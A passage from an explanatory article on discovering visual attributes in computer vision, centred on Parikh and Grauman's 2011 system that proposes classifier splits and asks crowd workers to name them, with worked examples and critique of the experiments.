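# Discovering visual attributes and asking people to name them

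## What visual attributes are and how their vocabularies were first chosen

A visual attribute is a property, such as "spotted", "furry" or "has wheels", that several kinds of thing share and that a computer can detect in a picture. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, began seriously studying attributes around 2009 as an intermediate step in recognizing objects. Most earlier recognition systems went straight from measurements of the image to a category label such as "dog" or "bus". A system with attributes first detects that the object is furry and has a snout and four legs, then uses those attributes to label it "dog".

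A recognition system's attribute vocabulary is the set of attributes it uses, which a person or an algorithm has to choose. From about 2009 to 2016, several research groups used algorithms to search for good candidates and then checked whether people could name them. People often summarize this work by saying that the most useful properties were often the ones without names. Judging that summary requires knowing what "useful" and "without names" meant in each experiment, and first how a recognition system uses an attribute.

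### From picture to attribute to category

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) started by representing each object as a list of 9,751 numbers. They measured the colors, textures, edge directions and small recurring patches inside a box drawn around the object, and counted how often each kind occurred. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each object is a point in a space with one dimension per number. This is called the feature space, and objects with similar measurements lie close together in it.

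Suppose two numbers describe each photograph of an animal. The first, x₁, measures how strongly light and dark alternate in the animal's coat, and the second, x₂, measures how brown the coat is. Invented values for four photographs are zebra (5, 1), leopard (5, 3), lion (1, 3) and polar bear (1, 1). The vertical line x₁ = 3 separates the zebra and the leopard from the lion and the polar bear. This line is an attribute classifier. A new photograph gets a yes if it falls to the right of the line and a no if it falls to the left, and a reasonable name for the attribute would be "patterned". In a space with more than two dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the division of images it makes is called a split.

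Plenty of other lines would separate the same four animals. The standard tool of the period, the linear support vector machine (SVM), picks the one with the widest empty strip around it, and the width of that strip is the margin. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where the weights w set the direction of the boundary and b its position, and answers yes when the score is positive. For "patterned" the score works out as x₁/2 − 3/2, which gives +1 for the zebra and the leopard and −1 for the other two. The margin is 2/‖w‖, here 4. Real photographs are messier, and some zebra in deep shade will land on the wrong side, so the training procedure tolerates violations at a price. Martin, in *Attributes*, a set of lecture slides, gives essentially this formula, here with the constant b written out:

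$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here yᵢ is +1 if training image i has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't, ξᵢ is the amount by which image i breaks the rule, and C sets the penalty for each violation relative to the penalty for a narrower margin.

A second SVM, trained on the same photographs for "brown", would have the horizontal line x₂ = 2 as its boundary. Together, the two SVMs give each animal a pair of outputs: zebra yes/no, leopard yes/yes, lion no/yes, polar bear no/no. The second stage of the system, the category classifier, receives only these outputs. *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) formally defines each attribute as a function from the feature space to {0, 1}, and uses a classifier h to map the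 resulting string of zeros and ones to a category.

The two attributes are enough to tell the four animals apart. A vocabulary that helps to tell the categories of interest apart is discriminative. If tigers are added, the two attributes are no longer enough, because a tiger is patterned and brown, like the leopard. The system then needs another split, and the word "striped" describes one that separates tigers from leopards. Cats and dogs are harder because, as Farhadi and colleagues point out, they look different in many ways that are difficult to describe. A split is nameable when people can see what changes across it and put a word to it, but the SVM's arithmetic does not ensure that a good split is nameable.

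### What a name adds

Attribute names don't affect how well a system sorts pictures into known categories. Relabeling "patterned" as "attribute 1" would leave every score the same. Names matter when information has to pass between the system and a person.

The clearest case is recognizing a category with no example pictures. Without the leopard, the other three animals in the training photographs above still produce the same two boundaries, so a person can tell the system that a leopard is patterned and brown, and a photograph at (5, 3) will match that description. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) argued that this situation is normal, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and few have collections of labeled images. Gao (2016) gives the results in lecture slides with the same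 title. The better of two methods trained one classifier per attribute and compared the outputs with a description of each unseen animal. It was right 40.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 65.9% for ordinary training with example images. The other method trained classifiers for the familiar animals, inferred the attributes from those, and was right 27.8% of the time.

Farhadi and colleagues ran a similar test on twelve kinds of object that their attribute classifiers had not been trained on, including wolves, carriages and centaurs. Lists of attributes alone gave 32.5% accuracy, about the same as training on the raw features of eight example pictures per category. That is impressive for a verbal description, though a user who has a few dozen photographs would do better to use them.

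Names also let a system describe an object it cannot identify, or point out unusual features of one it can. Farhadi and colleagues' system could report that an airplane had no visible wing, or that a dining table had "skin". Names help with search and dialogue too. A user can look for pictures by keyword, and Parikh and Grauman mention a bird-identification system that asks its user about the bird's visible features.

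All of this assumes that the "wheel" classifier detects wheels, which may not be true. In the main training set of Farhadi and colleagues, nearly everything with wheels was also metallic (the two labels had a correlation of 0.71), so an SVM could score well on "wheel" by detecting metal. In their second set of images, which included wooden carriages, the labels had a correlation of only 0.17, but the two classifiers' predictions had a correlation of 0.56. To correct this, they selected the features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, did the same within motorbikes, buses and trains, and trained the final wheel classifier on those features only. The correlation between the predictions fell to 0.28. Recognition from descriptions rose from 25.2% to the 32.5% above. The share of correct reports rose from 54.8% to 68.2% for missing parts and from 24.5% to 47.3% for unexpected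 attributes, though more than half of the latter were still wrong, such as a report that a bicycle's handlebars were a "horn".

### Lists written by experts

The obvious way to get a vocabulary is to write one down. The best-known example is the vocabulary of Animals with Attributes, the dataset Lampert and colleagues released with their paper. The dataset has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table with 85 attribute values for each kind, according to its download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009).

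The table is older than the images. ISTA credits it to two works from cognitive science, the earlier of which is a 1991 article by Osherson, Stern and colleagues. *Default Probability* proposed a model of how people judge probabilities when they have no frequencies to go on, and compared its predictions with the answers of undergraduates who reasoned about mammals. So the attributes had proved useful for studying how people think about animals, but nobody had chosen them for use with photographs. Gao's examples include life habits and geography alongside shape and color. A classifier can detect one of them, "eats bamboo", in a photograph only indirectly, for example through black-and-white fur or green stalks in the background.

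Lampert and colleagues also assigned the values to whole classes. If pandas eat bamboo, a picture of a sleeping panda counts as a positive example of eating bamboo. This saves a lot of labor because one table row covers hundreds of pictures. Gao gives that saving as a reason for the design, since people can usually supply such facts from general knowledge. It also makes some training labels false for their pictures. Academic Torrents' *Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) dataset* describes a replacement that has 37,322 images collected in 2016 and keeps the same 50 animals and 85 attributes.

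Farhadi and colleagues wrote their own list of 64 attributes, with pictures in mind from the start. The list covered shapes ("is cylindrical"), parts ("has head") and materials ("is furry"). They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to label roughly 12,000 objects from 20 categories. Even for such plain properties, two workers agreed only 84.1% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 84.3% of the time.

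The usual complaint about expert lists is their cost. Martin notes that labels for a given attribute are easy to buy on Mechanical Turk, but that having experts decide which attributes to include is expensive and does not scale. Parikh and Grauman raise the deeper problem that experts can list true properties that the available features do not capture, so no boundary in the feature space will separate images that have the property from those that don't.

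A list of attributes may not be enough to distinguish categories, even if every attribute is detected perfectly. Farhadi and colleagues tested this by giving naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, the human labels for all 64 attributes instead of the images. It identified the correct category 74% of the time. Naive Bayes treats attributes as if they were independent, so a more sophisticated method might have done somewhat better with the same labels. But some cats and dogs had identical labels for all 64 attributes, so no method could distinguish them using those labels alone.

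### Words mined from the web

Existing text may supply attribute words without the expense of experts. Berg, Berg and Shih, in *Automatic Attribute Discovery and Characterization from Noisy Web Data* (2010), collected 37,795 pictures of shoes, handbags, earrings and ties from a shopping site, along with the sellers' descriptions. Every phrase of up to four words that occurred more than 200 times became a candidate attribute.

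Most such phrases describe nothing visible, so Berg and colleagues tested each one for what they called "visualness". Without any human labeling, they trained a classifier for each phrase to distinguish pictures whose descriptions contained it from pictures whose descriptions did not, then measured how well the classifier predicted the phrase on pictures held back from training. Average precision was 95% for "front platform" and 91% for "stiletto", but only 41% for "pretty" and 40% for "appeal".

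To compare the ranking with human judgment, Berg and colleagues took the ten highest and ten lowest phrases for each product. They showed Mechanical Turk workers example pictures with and without each phrase, then asked them to sort new pictures the same way. A phrase counted as visual if the workers sorted its pictures well. The two methods agreed on whether a phrase was visual for 70% of the phrases for shoes, 80% for earrings and handbags, and 90% for ties. Both methods split the twenty phrases into equal halves, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and the 70% for shoes means they disagreed on six of the twenty. The test also left out the middle of the ranking, where the doubtful cases must be.

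Sellers use different words for the same thing, such as "peep-toe" and "open-toe", so Berg and colleagues merged phrases that carried nearly the same information about the pictures. One group of words merged as synonyms contained "stiletto", "sexy", "traction" and "fabulous". Their method also classed "wedding" as a color, because wedding shoes tend to share a color scheme. Both results reflect real regularities in the pictures, but they don't match what a person would mean by "traction" or "wedding".

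Vittayakorn (2016), in *Visual Attribute Discovery and Analyses from Web-Data*, a dissertation supervised by Tamara Berg, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Her method compares the distribution of neuron activations on pictures that come with a given word and pictures that don't. The further apart the two distributions are, the more visual the word is. She learned hundreds of attributes this way, from collections that included listings on the craft marketplace Etsy. The depth of the layer where a word made the most difference indicated whether the word referred to something simple or more abstract.

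Better measurement does not help with attributes that nobody mentions, and people rarely write down what everyone can see. Parikh and Grauman doubt, for example, that any web page mentions that highways and kitchens are both man-made, or that televisions and microwave ovens are both rectangular. Berg and colleagues had noticed on a small scale that descriptions of black shoes quite often leave out the word "black". The problem is worse for offices and hallways, which, unlike shoes, have no sellers to describe them. *What Helps Where*, by Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues, is among the papers that used linguistic knowledge bases to decide what to transfer from one category to another, which removes the dependence on captions. Parikh and Grauman's remaining objection applies to any text source, because the words that describe a category well may not distinguish it from similar categories.

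### Splits that nobody named

Farhadi and colleagues also used a third method, alongside their list of 64 attributes. Because cats and dogs shared every named attribute, they had the computer generate more at random. For each new attribute, it randomly chose one to five categories or named attributes for each side of a split, such as cats on one side and dogs on the other, and ignored objects that belonged to neither side. It also randomly chose a subset of the features, such as texture only, and trained a linear SVM to separate the two sides. They repeated this tens of thousands of times and kept 1,000 splits that the SVMs predicted well on held-out images. Such an attribute can only be described in terms like "cats and dogs have it but sheep and horses don't".

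The table below shows the effect on accuracy for the 20 familiar categories, with a linear SVM as the category classifier. People made up more than 5,000 of the roughly 12,000 objects, so a system could score well overall by recognizing little besides people. Averaging over categories corrects for this. The rows marked "selected" use features chosen within each category, as described above for wheels.

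| Input to the category classifier | Overall accuracy | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features, no attributes | 58.5% | 35.5% |
| 64 named attributes | 54.6% | 28.4% |
| 64 named and 1,000 unnamed | 59.4% | 37.7% |
| 64 named (selected) | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| 64 named and 1,000 unnamed (selected) | 58.3% | 38.1% |

Named attributes alone did worse than the raw features without attributes. Adding the unnamed ones raised the average over categories by 9.3 points, or by 3.8 with selected features. The gain over the raw features was small, though, and it disappeared when logistic regression, another simple classifier, replaced the SVM. No combination of attributes then matched the raw features' 54.6%. Farhadi and colleagues concluded that attributes did not significantly help with ordinary recognition of familiar categories.

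The benefit was much larger when examples were scarce. On the twelve new categories, using attributes with about 40 pictures per category worked as well as using raw features with almost 200. The unnamed attributes performed about equally well on these categories with or without the named ones, so the 64 words were almost unnecessary for telling the categories apart.

This is probably the earliest result in the attribute literature that fits the summary about useful properties without names, but it supports that summary less firmly than it seems to. There were 1,000 unnamed attributes and only 64 named ones, which gave the unnamed set a large advantage. The computer had also built the unnamed attributes to separate categories and discarded the splits that were hard to predict, while the named list was not filtered this way. Most importantly, nobody had tried to name the unnamed attributes.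 They lacked names because of how Farhadi and colleagues made them, and some may well have matched properties that anyone could have pointed out.

Farhadi and colleagues could accept this because they kept both kinds of attribute, the 64 for talking to people and the 1,000 for accuracy. Parikh and Grauman wanted a single vocabulary for both purposes, but they recognized that this might not be possible because nameability and discriminativeness "appear to be at odds". The words an expert chooses may not match any workable boundary in feature space, and people may have no word for the boundaries that do work. Their 2011 system proposes a split and asks people to name it, which makes it possible to measure how many of the splits that separate categories well can also be named.

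## The 2011 system that proposes a split and asks people to name it

The system that Parikh and Grauman built starts with pictures that carry only category labels, and no list of words.

One round of the system runs as follows:

1. Classify the training pictures using the current vocabulary, and count how often the classifier mistakes each category for each other one.
2. Pick out a group of categories that it often confuses with one another.
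3. Find a split that divides the pictures of those categories into two groups with a wide gap between them.
4. Assign each category as a whole to one side, and retrain the split on that basis.
5. Predict whether a person could name the split. If not, discard it and look for another.
6. Show a person a collage of pictures that runs from one side of the split to the other, and ask what changes.
7. If the person names the change, add the attribute to the vocabulary, retrain the category classifier and return to step 1.

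The person needs no expertise and may use any word to name a split. Only their decision to accept or reject the split affects later rounds, not the word they choose.

### The pictures and their features

Parikh and Grauman tried the system on eight kinds of animal from Animals with Attributes and eight kinds of outdoor scene. *Modeling the Shape of the Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2001) supplied the scene pictures and one of the two kinds of feature, the gist descriptor, which records the layout of a picture without identifying any object in it. Oliva and Torralba's published code divides the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and measures the strength of edges in eight directions at four scales in each cell. This gives 32 numbers per cell, or 512 in total. The other feature is a color histogram of 45 numbers, which counts the pixels at 15 levels in each of three color channels.

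Parikh and Grauman then used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which labeled categories differ most, to compress each kind of feature to seven numbers. Eight categories yield at most seven such directions. Any visual difference that doesn't help separate these categories is therefore mostly lost before the search for splits begins.

### Choosing which categories to separate

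The following example, worked by hand, illustrates one round with five of the eight scene categories. It is not a record of the system running. The percentages in the table are real, but they come from Oliva and Torralba's classifier, an SVM with curved boundaries trained on 100 pictures per category. All later numbers are invented. The example assumes that the vocabulary already has a few attributes and that a category classifier using them makes the mistakes below. Each row is a true category and each column is a predicted one. Most rows add up to less than 100 because the table leaves out three categories.

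| | Highway | Coast | Open country | Mountain | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 87 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Coast | 8 | 79 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Open country | 5 | 13 | 71 | 6 | 3 |
| Mountain | 2 | 2 | 5 | 81 | 7 |
| Forest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 91 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The system treats it as a network that links every pair of categories, with stronger links between categories that the classifier confuses more often. We can get one strength per pair by adding the mistakes in both directions. This gives 12 + 13 = 25 for coast and open country, 13 for mountain and forest, 12 for highway and coast, 11 for open country and mountain, and 9 for highway and open country. The remaining links have a strength of 4 or less.

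The task is now to cut the network into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Simply minimizing the total strength of the links that the cut crosses doesn't work well, because a single category has few links and is cheap to slice off. Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, ran into this problem when they divided pictures into regions. Their solution was to measure the cost of a cut relative to how strongly each side connects to the network as a whole:

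$$\text{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{assoc}(A,V)}+\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{assoc}(B,V)}$$

Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between groups A and B, and V is the whole network. The term assoc(A, V) adds up the link strengths of every member of A, so links inside A count twice.

The five scene categories show the difference. Separating forest from the other four cuts links with a total strength of 17, the lowest total for any split. But forest then loses all of its links, so the normalized cut is 17/17 + 17/143, or about 1.12. Separating mountain and forest from the other three cuts links with a total strength of 21, but the normalized cut is only 21/47 + 21/113, or about 0.63, the lowest of the 15 ways to divide five categories in two. With many more categories, trying every split would take too long (Shi and Malik include a proof that the exact problem is NP-complete),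 so their method computes an approximate answer from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the link strengths.

The cut puts highway, coast and open country in one group, with an average link strength of 15.3, and mountain and forest in the other, with an average of 13. The first split should therefore deal with highway, coast and open country, where the confusion is greater.

### Finding a split

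For the next step the system ignores the category labels inside the group and looks for the widest gap among the pictures. The method is called maximum margin clustering. An ordinary SVM receives the labels yᵢ, but maximum margin clustering has to find them as well, so it searches over every way of labeling the pictures +1 or −1 for the one that would allow the widest margin. Zhang, Tsang and Kwok (2007), in *Maximum Margin Clustering Made Practical*, whose version Parikh and Grauman used, minimize the same quantity as an ordinary SVM, but over the labels as well as the boundary. They also add one condition:

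$$-\ell\le\sum_i y_i\le \ell$$

This condition keeps the two groups roughly equal in size, where ℓ is the largest difference allowed. Without it, the best solution would be to give every picture the same label, since a boundary with all the pictures on one side can have an infinite margin.

Hundreds of pictures have too many possible labelings to try them all. An obvious shortcut is to guess the labels with a simple clustering method, train an SVM on them, relabel each picture according to its side of the boundary, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues tried this on handwritten 3s and 9s. The initial guess had an error rate of 19.46%, and repeating the procedure hardly improved it. An SVM tends to push pictures well past the margin, and changing the label of a picture that far from the boundary greatly increases the penalty. Zhang and colleagues replaced the SVM's penalty with one that also applies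 to pictures too far on the correct side. This keeps pictures close to the boundary, where their labels can still change, and the procedure usually settles after about ten repetitions.

In the worked example, suppose that each picture has a single feature, a score for how rough the ground looks. There are three pictures per category:

| Category | Roughness scores |
|---|---|
| Highway | 1, 1, 2 |
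| Coast | 1, 2, 7 |
| Open country | 6, 7, 7 |

The coast picture with a score of 7 shows dunes covered in long grass. The widest gap in the scores is between 2 and 6, so clustering puts the boundary at 4, separating five smooth pictures from four rough ones.

The system then returns to the category labels and puts each picture on the side that holds most of its category, a step that Parikh and Grauman call purifying the clusters. Two of the three coasts are on the smooth side, so the dunes move there too. A new SVM trained on these corrected groups, with the penalty C set to 1, computes the score 0.4x − 1.8, which moves the boundary from 4 to 4.5. The dunes still fall on the rough side because the SVM allows one exception to keep a wide margin.

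Purification makes the training labels uniform within each category, but the finished attribute can still vary between pictures of the same category. It can vary even more in categories outside the group, because the system runs the new classifier on the whole training set without requiring all mountains, for example, to get the same answer. Parikh and Grauman point out that some cows are spotted and others are not, a difference that the class-level table of Animals with Attributes cannot record.

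The clustering step's weakness is that it can leave the most confused pair of categories together. Confusion determines which categories go into the step, but only the width of the gap determines how they are split. In the example, the gap happens to separate coast from open country, the most confused pair. If a wider gap had separated highways from the other two categories, the system would have split them there and left the 25 mistakes between coast and open country for a later round.

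### Predicting whether people can name it

To avoid wasting time on splits that nobody can name, Parikh and Grauman tried to predict whether a split was nameable before showing it to the annotator.

Seven weights and the constant b describe a boundary in a space of seven features. If we treat these eight numbers as coordinates, each split is a point in a space of possible splits. The example has one feature, so its split needs two numbers and lies at (0.4, −1.8). Parikh and Grauman assumed that the splits people can name occupy only part of the space of possible splits, and that this part has a regular shape, which they called the nameability manifold. They stated the hypothesis on their conference poster as "There is structure in the visual properties people can name".

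They had only indirect reasons to expect this. Earlier researchers had found strong statistical regularities in natural images and used them for jobs such as removing haze from photographs. Research on learning several tasks together had also suggested that some classifiers are better candidates than others before anyone looks at the task at hand. But neither finding involved words, so nameable splits could still have had no regular shape, and only an experiment could show whether they did.

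To describe the shape, Parikh and Grauman used a statistical model from Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*. Principal component analysis takes a cloud of points and finds the few directions in which it spreads the most. Tipping and Bishop's version assumes that each point t starts at a random position on a flat sheet and then moves off it by a small random amount:

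$$t = Wx+\mu+\varepsilon,\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The vector μ is the center of the sheet, the columns of W give its directions, x is the position on it, and σ² controls how far points stray from it. A single flat sheet cannot follow a curved surface, so the full model combines several:

$$p(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,p(t\mid i)$$

Here πᵢ is the share of points that belong to sheet i. Parikh and Grauman used five sheets (M = 5) with three dimensions each. They fitted the model to the splits that people had accepted, computed p(t) for each new split, and showed the split to a person only if p(t) was above a threshold. They chose the threshold by cross-validation, testing it on examples left out of the fitting.

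Suppose that accepted splits lie around one sheet, with a variance of 4 along it and 0.25 away from it. Two new splits are each 2 units from the center, one along the sheet and the other at a right angle to it. The model's density is proportional to exp(−½ × distance² / variance), which gives exp(−0.5) for the first split and exp(−8) for the second, so the first is about 1,800 times as probable under the model. A new split can therefore be quite different from every earlier one and still pass, as long as it differs in a direction in which accepted splits already vary.

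The model can adapt to one person's habits, because that person's answers determine its shape. It also needs no agreement about names. If one annotator calls a split "rural" and another calls it "green", both have accepted it, and the point goes into the model either way. (Kovashka and Grauman (2015) later studied such differences in interpretation directly, and built separate models for the shades of meaning that users attach to an attribute.)

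At the start there are no accepted splits to fit the model to. In their experiments, Parikh and Grauman skipped the prediction until the vocabulary had at least three named attributes. Three is very few for a model of this size. By Tipping and Bishop's formula, a three-dimensional sheet in an eight-dimensional space takes 22 numbers to describe its shape and spread, plus eight for its center. Five sheets and their shares come to 154 numbers, while three splits supply only 24, so the early predictions can't reflect much of the true shape of the nameable region. To get around this, Parikh and Grauman suggest filling the space beforehand with attributes that people have already named, possibly on other images.

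### The risk of repeating past answers

Tipping and Bishop note that a probability model of this kind can, among other uses, measure the "degree of novelty" of a new data point. Parikh and Grauman's filter relies on the same quantity. A low p(t) means that a split is unlike the ones people have named so far, and the filter classes such a split as one people can't name. This would be reasonable after hundreds of varied answers, but after five answers about color, the filter could reject an obvious split about shape.

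Parikh and Grauman called this danger a possible lack of exploration and gave two reasons not to worry much about it. First, the model has several sheets, so it can accept splits that fall between earlier ones. Second, the system looks for splits that separate categories the current vocabulary confuses, which pushes it toward new properties. They also noted that lowering the threshold makes the filter less selective.

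The argument about new properties is weaker than it looks, because searching for confused categories adds variety to the splits that reach the filter but doesn't affect which ones pass. The filter tends to discard unusual splits. Nobody sees the discarded splits, so the system gets no feedback when it discards a good one. It also never generates the same split twice, so a good split lost in an early round does not come back when the model has improved. Lowering the threshold addresses the problem directly, but it also shows the annotator more pictures that mean nothing to them.

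The model also learns less from rejections than it could. The sheets describe only accepted splits, so a rejected split can at most influence the threshold. This system's successor, *Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition* by Duan, Parikh and colleagues, trained its filter with accepted candidates as positive examples and rejected ones as negative examples.

### What the annotator sees

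A split that passes the filter is only a list of weights, so the system turns it into something a person can judge. It arranges training pictures by their distance from the boundary, takes the range of distances that contains 95% of the pictures to remove outliers, and divides that range into 15 bins of equal width. It then selects three pictures from each bin to make a collage three pictures high and 15 wide, which runs from one side of the split to the other. Each picture's border is darker or lighter according to its distance from the boundary, and fading bars above and below the collage mark where the sides change.

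The three pictures in each bin are the ones closest to the median on all the other dimensions of the feature space. Suppose the rough landscapes in the worked example also tend to be darker than the smooth ones. If the pictures were chosen at random, roughness and darkness would change together, and an annotator might well answer "dark". If brightness is one of the features, choosing pictures of middling brightness in every bin leaves roughness as the main thing that changes. Parikh and Grauman also tried variants, including one that sampled from dense regions of the data, and got very similar collages.

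This only controls for what the features measure. The gist descriptor contains no color, for example, so a collage for a gist split may shift from gray to green, and the selection won't correct for it. The outermost bins may also have few pictures near the median, so the system has to take the closest ones available.

If 95% of the pictures in the worked example lie within 3 units of the boundary, each bin covers 0.4 units of roughness. The left end of the collage might show calm water and asphalt, the middle wet sand or short turf, and the right end tall grass. An annotator could reasonably name this split "grassy".

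Parikh and Grauman asked workers on Mechanical Turk to name the property that changes from left to right and to say whether it increases or decreases. Workers could name characteristics such as color, layout or general feel, but not objects, scenes or animals. Without that rule, they could have answered "highway", and the attributes would have repeated the categories. The workers also rated how obvious the property was on a scale from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). Parikh and Grauman deliberately didn't call the lowest rating "unnameable", so that workers would always look for a pattern before giving up.

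In the experiments, Parikh and Grauman used this rating to decide whether to add a split to the vocabulary. Twenty workers saw each collage, and the split counted as nameable if their average rating was above 3. Every worker had to type in a name, but the labels "NAMED" and "UNNAMED" in the supplementary material are based on the ratings alone. A nameable split in this study is therefore one that people found obvious, even if they gave it different names.

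Parikh and Grauman cited an experiment by Oliva and Torralba as evidence that people can find a property in a set of pictures that a computer has arranged. In the experiment, 17 observers sorted 81 scene pictures into two groups, then split them into four and finally eight. They had to explain their criteria and, much as in the 2011 instructions, could not use objects or types of scene. About 83% used openness at some point and 77% used naturalness, so people do notice such properties, and largely the same ones. But the observers chose their own criteria, so the experiment did not test the harder task of recognizing a criterion that a computer has chosen.

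*A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014) raises the separate objection that people can perceive a property without having a word for it. Someone who has never heard of minimalism can still rank pictures of living rooms by how minimalist they are. The loop can't use that ability because it keeps only the splits that people name.

### Adding the attribute and starting again

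If the annotator accepts the split, the system computes its value for every training picture and retrains the category classifier with the extra attribute. The split's weights also become a new data point for the nameability model. If the annotator rejects the split, or the filter has already discarded it, the system moves on to the next group of confused categories, which would be mountain and forest in the worked example. After that, it cuts the network into further groups and takes them in order of their average confusion. When those run out, it picks categories at random and clusters their pictures. In the first round, the system clusters the pictures of all the categories at once, because an empty vocabulary produces no confusion matrix.

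Suppose that "grassy" joins the vocabulary, and the retrained classifier now confuses coast and open country 5 times instead of 25, and highway and open country 2 times instead of 9. If all other links stay the same, the split with the lowest normalized cut, about 0.54, now puts highway and coast in one group and open country, mountain and forest in the other. Previously, the lowest cut separated mountain and forest from the rest. The link between highway and coast has a strength of 12, compared with an average of 9.3 in the other group, so the system next looks for a visible difference between roads and water.

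The method is greedy, meaning that each round resolves the most pressing confusion without planning ahead. It may therefore miss a split that would have made two later ones unnecessary. Parikh and Grauman compare the vocabulary they hoped to build to the game of twenty questions, where a few well-chosen questions quickly narrow down the possibilities. A greedy search doesn't guarantee the shortest list of questions, but it avoids asking the annotator about distinctions the vocabulary already makes. The loop ends when it has collected enough named attributes or the annotator's time runs out.

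Little in this procedure depends on which features it uses. When Parikh and Grauman used gist and color together, the system switched between the two until it found a split that passed the filter, and it kept a separate nameability model for each. For pictures of six male celebrities, *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes* used features from horizontal blocks of the face instead of the whole picture, so the system could find splits that concern only part of a face. Workers shown one of the resulting collages answered "smiling".

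## What the 2011 experiments showed about names and accuracy

Parikh and Grauman collected people's answers before testing their system. They asked people about every split the system could propose and stored the decisions for the system to look up. This worked because only the decision to accept or reject a split affects later rounds. The stored decisions let them repeat each run ten times and compare different versions of the system on the same answers.

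### The candidate splits

The system makes a split by clustering the pictures of one group of categories, so it can propose as many splits as there are groups. With eight categories, a group has between two and eight members, and the number of groups is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{8}\binom{8}{i}=28+56+70+56+28+8+1=247$$

There are 247 splits for each combination of dataset and feature. The animals and the scenes each had gist features and color features, which makes 988 splits in all. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged each one, for a total of 19,760 answers. (The poster by Parikh and Grauman gives a total of about 25,000, which includes the celebrity faces.)

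The scene categories were coast, forest, highway, inner city, mountain, open country, street and tall building. The animals were elephant, giant panda, giraffe, gorilla, leopard, lion, polar bear and sheep. Parikh and Grauman picked animals that share some properties but are still distinct, and tried no other selection. Each category had 200 pictures for training and 100 for testing.

The search had already selected these splits for how well they separate pictures, so they are far from a random sample of the ways to divide eight categories. If each category can go on either side or be left out, there are 3,025 possible splits. For each group of categories, the clustering step proposes only the split with the widest gap it can find. The experiments include no deliberately useless splits for comparison.

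### What the workers answered

Of all the ratings, 4% were "very subtle", 19% "somewhat subtle", 44% "somewhat obvious" and 32% "obvious", which averages about 3.05 on the scale from 1 to 4. A split counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. This cutoff was close to the overall average, so a slightly different one could have reclassified many splits. Parikh and Grauman's supplementary material gives a slightly different cutoff, an average of 3 or more.

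Parikh and Grauman report that workers agreed strongly about obviousness, because the standard deviation of the ratings was above 0.25 for only 3% of the collages. Taken literally, this means that at least 19 of the 20 workers gave the same rating to nearly every collage, which is hard to believe for such a vague question. The figure makes more sense if it is the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by √20. Individual workers could then differ by a full point while the average stayed fairly stable. But if the averages are uncertain by up to 0.25, the label of a split near the cutoff depends partly on which 20 workers rated it.

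The workers agreed less about words. For the 50 most obvious splits, about 12 of the 20 gave the same word on average. For the 50 subtlest, about 6 did. Parikh and Grauman published a random sample of the names, including these:

| Pictures and features | Some of the names |
|---|---|
| Scenes, color | snow, evergreen, warmth, slope, architecture, civilization |
| Scenes, gist | rocky, paved, geometric, serene, brown, educational establishments |
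| Animals, color | orange, furry white, dotted, long-neck, lonely, attacking |
| Animals, gist | thick fur, long-leg, white and black, endangered, climbs, unfriendly |

Some of these names can't describe what the split measures. A color histogram contains no information about necks, and gist features contain none about color, yet workers answered "long-neck" for a color split and "white and black" for a gist split. The color split probably grouped giraffes together by their coats, which filled one end of the collage with giraffes. The workers saw whole photographs and named the most noticeable thing that changed. Farhadi and colleagues had the same problem with wheels and metal, except that here the name comes after the classifier.

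In their workshop paper, Parikh and Grauman report that the system described a picture of a zebra, which was not among its training categories, as "black", "white" and "long-neck". They call such descriptions qualitatively meaningful. The first two words are right, but "long-neck" is not, which shows that a name that suited the training animals can fail on a new one.

More than half of the nameable attributes applied to at least three of the eight categories, so most of the names were not simply substitutes for category labels.

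### Predicting which splits people would accept

Parikh and Grauman tested the hypothesis behind the filter by fitting its statistical model to the splits that workers had rated as obvious, leaving out one split at a time and predicting whether it was nameable. The predictions were significantly better than chance for both datasets and both kinds of feature. A person would also accept a larger share of the proposed splits when the filter was on.

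The improvement was useful but modest. The bars in both charts are all below about 70%, so the filter was apparently wrong on at least three in ten splits.

Leaving out one split at a time is also a lenient test. The group of all eight scenes and the group of seven scenes without "street" can easily produce almost the same boundary. If one is left out, the other stays in the training data, and the model can do well by matching a near-duplicate. A stricter test would leave out every split that involves a given category, or train on scenes and predict for animals. Parikh and Grauman list a universal model of nameability as future work, so the experiments support the hypothesis only within a single set of categories and one kind of feature.

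### Accuracy against splits chosen without regard to names

The next experiments measured how accurately the system recognized categories in new pictures. Parikh and Grauman published the results as curves, without a table of values. The accuracy axis runs from 20% to 35% for animals with color features and up to 80% for scenes with gist features. Guessing among eight categories would be right 12.5% of the time, so color alone was a weak basis for recognizing animals, with or without names.

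One test, which didn't use names, compared the search for confused categories with simpler versions that clustered two random categories, four random categories or all eight in each round. The search for confused categories reached higher accuracy with the same number of splits.

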